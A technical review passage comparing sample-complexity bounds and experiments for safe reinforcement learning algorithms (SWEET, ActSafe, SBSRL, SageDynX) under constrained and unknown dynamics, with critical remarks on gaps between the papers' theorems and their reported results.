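| Gaussian process, with a factor for the number of states | 5.4 million or more |
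| Gaussian process, counting wide intervals over the whole run | 8,000 or more |
| Local average, λ = 1 | 38,800 |
| Local average, λ = 0.01 | 2,000 |

With λ = 1, the first term takes up 0.08 of the permitted half-width of 0.1, and each state needs 97 readings. With λ = 0.01, the learner averages only the readings at the state itself and needs 5 per state. Sharing readings between neighbours doesn't make up for this difference, because one reading counts for at most five states. On an open grid D is 38, so the bounds on the number of steps are 1.5 million for λ = 1 and 76,000 for λ = 0.01.

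These are worst-case bounds, and the experiments gave the opposite ranking. The paper acknowledges that its method is less sample-efficient than the Gaussian process and needs more iterations to expand the safe region. However, the method takes less computing time. On Mars terrain, its safety phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP with early stopping.

The paper proves that the safety phase ends, but it does not prove that the certified region is complete at that point. Its proof of near-optimal reward relies on a lemma by Wachi and Sui that requires the region to be complete.

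The Mars results also contain an error. The paper reports 1,979 certified safe states, against 674 for SNO-MDP, but a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 states, and a sixth of them were unsafe. Even with correct figures, the comparison would favour the new method, because SNO-MDP is designed to stop early and leave parts of the region uncertified. SNO-MDP had one safety violation in this test and the new method had none, but SNO-MDP ran with a fixed multiplier that no theorem covers.

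## Reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics

A rover that knows where each move leads can plan a safe route before it sets off. If it also has to learn its dynamics, even the next move may take it somewhere unexpected. Most theorems for this setting use a CMDP, so a policy counts as safe when its expected total cost per episode stays within a budget τ. Suppose the cart's policy now adjusts the gain many times during an episode, and an episode costs 1 if the cart hits the end of the track and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, so with τ = 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten still counts as safe.

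### When only the final policy has to be safe

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, studied CMDPs with S states, A actions, N constraints and episodes of H steps. The learner knows the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1 per step, but not the transition probabilities. Their first algorithm uses a generative model, a simulator that can start in any state and try any action. It samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and computes a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's reward is within ε of the best and it exceeds no budget by more than ε, provided that the total number of samples is at least

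256 · S²AH³ · ln(12(N + 2)SAH/δ) / ε².

The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm, because each one is evaluated with the same estimated probabilities and a union bound makes the guarantee hold for all the constraints at once. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 543 billion samples for one constraint and 688 billion for a hundred, an increase of 27%.

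HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues summarise the extra samples needed, compared with unconstrained learning, as a factor logarithmic in the number of constraints. But their bound grows with S², while the best unconstrained bounds grow with S, which adds a further factor of 20 in the example. Analyses of unconstrained learning can use a recursive equation that the best policy satisfies, whereas their proof for the constrained case needs accurate estimates for all policies at once. They knew of no lower bound for CMDPs, so the extra factor may come from the proof.

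Neither algorithm is safe while it learns. The first samples dangerous state-action pairs as often as harmless ones. The second learns online and chooses a policy before each episode, but it is optimistic about costs as well as rewards, so it may run a policy if any plausible set of transition probabilities would keep that policy's costs within the limit. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues acknowledge that such learners violate constraints, and give this as a reason to keep the number of samples low.

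The guarantee also lets the final policy exceed its budget τ by up to ε. Ruling this out takes more samples. Suppose the learner knows every policy's total reward and cost to within e, with both totals between 0 and 1 per episode. To be sure of meeting the budget, it accepts only policies with an estimated cost of at most τ − e, which may exclude the best policy within budget. Let Δ be the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost of any policy. A mixture that runs the safest policy with probability 2e/Δ, and the best one otherwise, passes the test and gives up at most 2e/Δ in reward. To keep this loss to at most ε, e can be at most εΔ/2, so the number of samples grows as 1/(ε²Δ²). With Δ = 0.1, e must be a twentieth of ε, which takes 400 times as many samples as e = ε. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, likewise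 found that ruling out any violation takes more samples when Δ is small.

### Staying within the budget while learning

A learner can stay within the budget during training if it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It considers only policies whose upper bound on cost is within the budget, and runs the one with the highest upper bound on reward. At first the bounds are so wide that no policy qualifies, so the learner needs a baseline policy already known to be safe, with an expected cost of at most τ − κ. The margin κ corresponds to the clearance at the seed in the example of the cart's gains.

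A small κ slows learning in two ways. First, the learner must estimate the baseline's cost accurately to determine how much of the budget is left for exploration. If the baseline crashes in 5% of episodes and the budget is 10%, then κ = 0.05. Estimating the crash rate to within κ/2 by counting crashes takes about 2,400 episodes at δ = 0.05, and halving κ quadruples that number.

Second, κ limits how much risk the learner can take with new policies. Suppose the learner knows nothing about a new policy, which might crash every time. It can still run that policy with probability 1/19 and the baseline otherwise, because the overall crash probability is then at most 10%. If the baseline crashes in 9% of episodes, the learner can run the new policy with probability at most 1/91. The expected-cost definition of safety permits this mixing, but joint safety would not.

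*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) cites an earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, that never exceeds the budget and loses a total reward proportional to √n/κ over n episodes. Its average loss per episode therefore falls below ε after a number of episodes proportional to 1/(κ²ε²).

### Exploring before the reward is known

OptPess-LP collects reward while it learns, whereas SWEET, an algorithm by Huang and colleagues, separates the two tasks. In the first phase, SWEET explores without a reward, and every policy it runs must stay within the cost budget. In the second, it receives a reward and possibly a new cost and budget, and must find a good policy without further trials. This two-phase approach resembles certifying a region before optimising in it, and it suits an engineer who expects the objective to change.

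SWEET needs an uncertainty U(π) for each policy π, a number that bounds the error in the policy's estimated total for every possible reward or cost, with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The version for finitely many states works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for one episode, beginning with the baseline, and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. If the baseline's estimated cost plus its uncertainty is still above τ − κ/2, run the baseline again.
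3. Otherwise, consider all policies whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is at most τ, and choose the one with the largest uncertainty.
4. Stop exploring when this largest uncertainty is below a threshold θ.
5. When the reward and the new budget arrive, choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the new budget.

To compute U, the learner assigns each state-action pair an imaginary reward inversely proportional to the number of times it has visited that pair. A policy's uncertainty is four times the square root of the total reward it would collect, with the total capped at 1. The most uncertain policy is therefore one that leads to rarely visited pairs.

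At step 4, the learner knows only that the policies it may run have low uncertainty, but the new budget may allow other policies. Huang and colleagues cover these by considering mixtures of a risky policy with the baseline. As the risky policy's share grows from zero, the upper bound on the mixture's cost starts at τ − κ/2 or less and at some point reaches τ. The bound has risen by at least κ/2 by then, and its total rise, up to the pure risky policy, is at most 2. They designed U to be concave along such mixtures, so at least a fraction κ/4 of U's total rise also happens before the bound reaches τ. U is still at most θ at that point, so the risky policy's uncertainty is at most 4θ/κ, or 80θ for κ = 0.05. The learner can therefore bound its uncertainty about policies it never ran, but this requires a stricter threshold.

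### How much is "nearly no additional"?

Without safety constraints, SWEET needs on the order of HS²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms, which matches the best unconstrained algorithm that Huang and colleagues cite. The table shows how many episodes are needed with constraints, where Δ is the gap between the exploration budget and the lowest possible expected cost, and Δ_min is a lower limit on this gap across all the budgets in both phases.

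| Setting | Episodes, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| No safety constraints | HS²A/ε² |
| Safe exploration, unconstrained planning | (HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²) |
| Safe exploration, then planning with a new budget | (HS²A/Δ²) · (1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²) |

As ε shrinks with everything else fixed, the sample bounds in all three rows grow at the same rate in S, A, H and ε. The title's claim is correct in this sense, but only if the margins are treated as constants. Since costs are never negative, Δ can't exceed the budget. A budget of 0.1 therefore multiplies the main term by at least 100 in the second row and, if the new budget is also 0.1, by at least 10,000 in the third. With budgets of 0.5 and a policy that never incurs a cost, the factors are only 4 and 16.

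For the example with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the first row gives 1.6 million episodes. With both budgets at 0.1, a policy that never crashes and κ = 0.05, the third row gives about 17 billion. Up to a tenth of those episodes could end in a crash without violating the guarantee. About 600 fresh episodes of a single finished policy are enough to estimate its crash rate to within 0.05, because that test doesn't have to cover every reward and budget that someone might choose later.

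The dependence on κ is stronger in SWEET's second version, which replaces the number of states with a dimension d. This version assumes that each transition probability is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. The learner doesn't know these vectors, but it has a finite collection of candidate models that includes the true one. Without constraints, the algorithm needs on the order of H³d⁴A²/ε² episodes, which improved on earlier results for this class.

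With constraints, the bound gains a factor of 1/κ² that also multiplies the term with ε, so a smaller safety margin raises the bound however small ε is. The constrained version has to take random actions at two consecutive steps to gather varied data, and each random action uses up some of the safety margin. Huang and colleagues set the probability of a random action to κ/6 at each of the two steps, which adds at most κ/3 to the expected cost. With κ = 0.05, both actions are random in only one episode out of 14,400 on average.

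### ActSafe: certifying policies instead of actions

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, let the state vary continuously. The next state is f(s, a) plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, where s is the current state, a is the action and f is unknown. They assume that

- each coordinate of f has an RKHS norm of at most B;
- f and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, and all policies are continuous;
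- the learner starts with at least one policy whose expected cost is within the budget.

The seed set now consists of policies. The learner uses the data to form the set of all functions that lie inside the Gaussian process intervals. A policy's pessimistic cost is the highest cost that any of these functions would give it. ActSafe certifies a new policy if it is close to a certified policy whose pessimistic cost is low enough. This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz step applied to policies instead of gains.

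The steps from one certified policy to the next can be very short. The allowance for the difference between two policies contains the term H²C_maxL_f‖π − π′‖/σ, where C_max is the highest cost per time step, L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f and ‖π − π′‖ is how far apart the two policies' actions are. With episodes of H = 100 time steps, C_max = L_f = 1 and σ = 0.1, a certified policy whose pessimistic cost is 5 below the budget can be used to certify only policies whose actions differ from its own by at most 0.00005. Reaching a policy whose actions differ by 1 would take about 20,000 such steps.

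ActSafe first runs the certified policy with the most total uncertainty along its path, and only later maximises reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, all episodes meet the budget in expectation. The final policy is within ε of the best one reachable in E expansion steps if the number n of exploration episodes satisfies

n ≥ K · (E + 1) · H⁶ · d_s(1 + √d_s)⁴ · γβ⁴ / ε².

Here d_s is the number of state coordinates, and K depends on the noise, the kernel and the largest reward and cost per step. The multiplier β and the information gain γ are as before, so γβ⁴ grows roughly as γ³. Doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 64, and going from 4 to 8 state coordinates multiplies it by about 5. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and ε = 5, the factor H⁶/ε² alone is 40 billion.

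In simulations of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, As and colleagues allowed ten episodes of exploration, during which ActSafe did not violate the safety constraints. A version that planned with the average model and ignored its uncertainty did violate them, as did an exploration method that did not account for safety. ActSafe's final reward was somewhat lower than that of the other two methods.

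The algorithm As and colleagues ran is simpler than the one in the theorem. It accepts any policy whose worst cost over the current intervals is within the budget, without requiring it to be close to a certified policy. A policy can pass this test and still be far from every certified policy, so the new set is not in general a subset of the original one, although they describe it that way. The rule is still safe if the intervals are valid and the learner computes the worst case exactly. The theorem about near-optimal reward doesn't cover this rule, just as SafeOpt's theorem didn't cover certification by GP lower bounds alone.

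### Sampling models instead of searching for the worst one

Finding the worst function inside the intervals is usually intractable, so practical algorithms approximate it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed an approximation that their proof covers. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts. In each episode, it clips these functions to the current intervals and requires a policy to stay below a slightly reduced budget under each clipped function.

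The proof requires at least one of the M functions to be within ζ of the true f everywhere. The true f doesn't have to be a random draw itself, unlike in the method by Tokmak and colleagues that also simulates complete functions. It only has to differ from a known prior model by a function of norm at most B. An error of ζ in f can change the expected cost of an episode by at most

ζ · √d_s · H²C_max / σ,

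and the algorithm reduces the budget by this amount.

These conditions make M enormous. Suppose a known safe policy has a margin of 5, and take four state coordinates, 100 steps, C_max = 1 and σ = 0.1. Then ζ has to be below 0.000025. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the probability that a random draw is that close to zero in all four coordinates at a given point is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The formula for M requires this accuracy at every point, so at δ = 0.05 it gives more than 10¹⁹ functions. Drawing them takes computing time rather than trials, and Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the safety theorem no longer applies with fewer draws.

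SBSRL also has a stricter condition on its starting policy than ActSafe, whose seed only has to be safe for the true dynamics. SBSRL needs at least one policy that is safe by a margin for every function within B prior standard deviations of the prior model. This requires a fairly good prior model, for instance from a simulator or existing data.

Unlike SWEET and ActSafe, SBSRL has no separate exploration phase. In each episode it maximises the estimated reward, subject to the safety constraints and a minimum amount of uncertainty along the path. The uncertainty requirement has no effect if the safe policy with the highest estimated reward is already informative enough. Once no safe policy meets the requirement, the learner stops and returns the safe policy with the highest estimated reward.

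With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode meets the budget in expectation, and the learner stops after at most n episodes, where n is the smallest number with

n ≥ Cγ³/ε².

The returned policy is then within ε of the best policy that can be reached from the starting policies along a continuous path of policies that all meet a slightly smaller budget. According to the proof, C grows as H⁶d_s². The bound has no factor for the number of expansion steps because the proof sums the uncertainty over the whole run, as the sharper count for StageOpt does.

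C also grows as 1/σ⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, so the bound gets worse as the process noise shrinks. This happens because the proof measures the difference between two models relative to the noise. An error of 0.01 in the predicted position hardly matters if noise scatters the positions by 0.1, but if the noise is 0.001, the two models' predictions no longer overlap. The bound becomes infinite as the noise vanishes, which reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of learning a nearly noise-free system.

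Both algorithms require γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, n. With the known growth rate for Matérn kernels, this means d < ν, where d counts state coordinates and actions together. The expansion theorem needed only d < 2ν. A pendulum has an angle, an angular velocity and a torque, so d = 3, which is already too large for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. The squared-exponential kernel satisfies the growth condition in any dimension, but for d = 3, γ³ grows as (log n)¹². With all constants set to 1, this falls below n only at about 10²⁰ episodes.

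The experiments again needed very few episodes. On the same two simulated systems, with five random seeds each, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than two variants of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

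### The neural-network versions

Both papers also replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and treat disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. The theorems don't cover these versions, because they require intervals that contain the true dynamics everywhere, and networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. SBSRL enforces the constraint under each member of the ensemble, but nothing guarantees that any member is close to the true dynamics.

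The networks also need data before their safety predictions are useful. As and colleagues tested ActSafe on simulated robots that navigate by camera images. They gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, in which violations didn't count. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the other methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. In harder tasks where the robot received a reward only at the goal, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version that explored only for reward, and violated the constraint once, on one of the tasks.

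Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a real remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second and had to drive around a pile of tyres. They first trained the ensemble on recordings of earlier drives. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its limit on collision energy. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. These results support planning for several models at once, but they don't show how many samples safe learning needs from scratch, because part of the learning came from the warm-up and the earlier recordings.

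### Learning without resets

All the methods so far reset the system at the start of each episode. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, remove the resets and strengthen the safety requirement, so that with probability at least 1 − δ the system must satisfy limits on its state and controls at every moment. This extends their 2024 work on exploration from known dynamics to unknown dynamics. They assume that the noise never exceeds a known size and that the system starts in a region where it can safely remain whatever the true dynamics are.

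The learner doesn't know exactly where its controls will take it, so it can't be sure of reaching a given uncertain state. It therefore makes a plan that is safe and returns to the known region under every plausible model, and that visits an uncertain state under at least one of them. If the real path stays close to that model's prediction, the learner reaches an informative state. If the path diverges, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the learner has collected useful data there.

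To guarantee a reading where the uncertainty is at least ε_c, the plan has to aim for a larger uncertainty ε_d, which allows for the divergence:

ε_d = ε_c + L_w(1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)) · (ε_c + η).

L bounds how fast two paths under the same policy can move apart, L_w does the same for the uncertainty, and η is the largest possible noise. The number of planning rounds is at most C₁β²γ/ε_c², where C₁ = 8H/log(1 + H/σ²). This bound adjusts the earlier count of wide intervals for a learner that updates its model only once per round.

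The horizon matters mainly through ε_c. With L = 1.05, L_w = 0.05 and a plan of 50 steps, ε_d is about 59ε_c + 58η. With 100 steps, the coefficient of ε_c is about 6,900. Without noise, keeping ε_d the same when the plan grows from 50 to 100 steps therefore takes over 13,000 times as many rounds, compared with 64 times as many under the bounds that grow as H⁶. With η = 0.001 and 50 steps, noise keeps ε_d from falling below 0.058, however much data is collected.

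| | ActSafe | SBSRL | Learning without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be safe | expected cost of each episode | expected cost of each episode | every state and control |
| Growth with the horizon H | H⁶ | H⁶ | exponential if L > 1 |
| Growth with the information gain | γ³ | γ³ | γ² |
| Growth with state dimension, apart from γ | about d_s³ | d_s² | logarithmic |

The difference in the first row comes from the proofs' noise assumptions. The proofs for ActSafe and SBSRL rely on normally distributed noise to limit how much a model error can change the expected cost. Vignola and colleagues note that with general sub-Gaussian noise and Lipschitz assumptions, their bound would also grow exponentially with the horizon.

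### A lower bound from a one-step problem

Prajapat and colleagues also show that some of this sampling is unavoidable. They consider a system that takes a single step, in which the next state is f(u) plus noise, u is the control and the reward is the next state. Each control then gives a noisy reading of f, the function to be maximised, so the problem is ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Any algorithm that learns to control the general class of systems must also solve this case, so the kernel-bandit lower bounds of Scarlett and colleagues apply. Those bounds assume normal noise, and the proof truncates its tails to make it bounded.

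The theorem states these bounds using d_s, the number of state coordinates, as the dimension. In the one-step problem, however, f takes only the control as input, so the dimension should be the number of controls, which may differ from d_s.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the lower bound contains the factor (log(B/ε))^(d_s/2). Prajapat and colleagues give their upper bound as (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))^(2d_s) and describe the two as matching up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can be large. With six state coordinates, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is 4.6, and raising it to the power 12 instead of 3 makes the result about 930,000 times larger. The gap is even larger for Matérn kernels. The construction behind the lower bound has neither a long horizon nor a safety constraint that matters, so it leaves open whether exponential growth with the horizon is necessary and how many samples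 safety adds.

SageDynX, the algorithm for maximising reward, stops exploring when the reward it can guarantee is close to the best reward that any plausible model allows, so it doesn't learn the dynamics everywhere. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone that had to follow a heart-shaped path and on a simulated racing car, with ten random seeds each. Measured against a controller that knew the dynamics exactly, SageDynX's total loss was about a tenth of that of a two-stage learner, which explored for the first 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before it began the task. The two-stage learner's loss fell once exploration ended, but the total includes everything it lost while exploring, and the researchers fixed the length of that phase in advance. The test therefore favours SageDynX unless performance during learning matters as much as performance afterwards.
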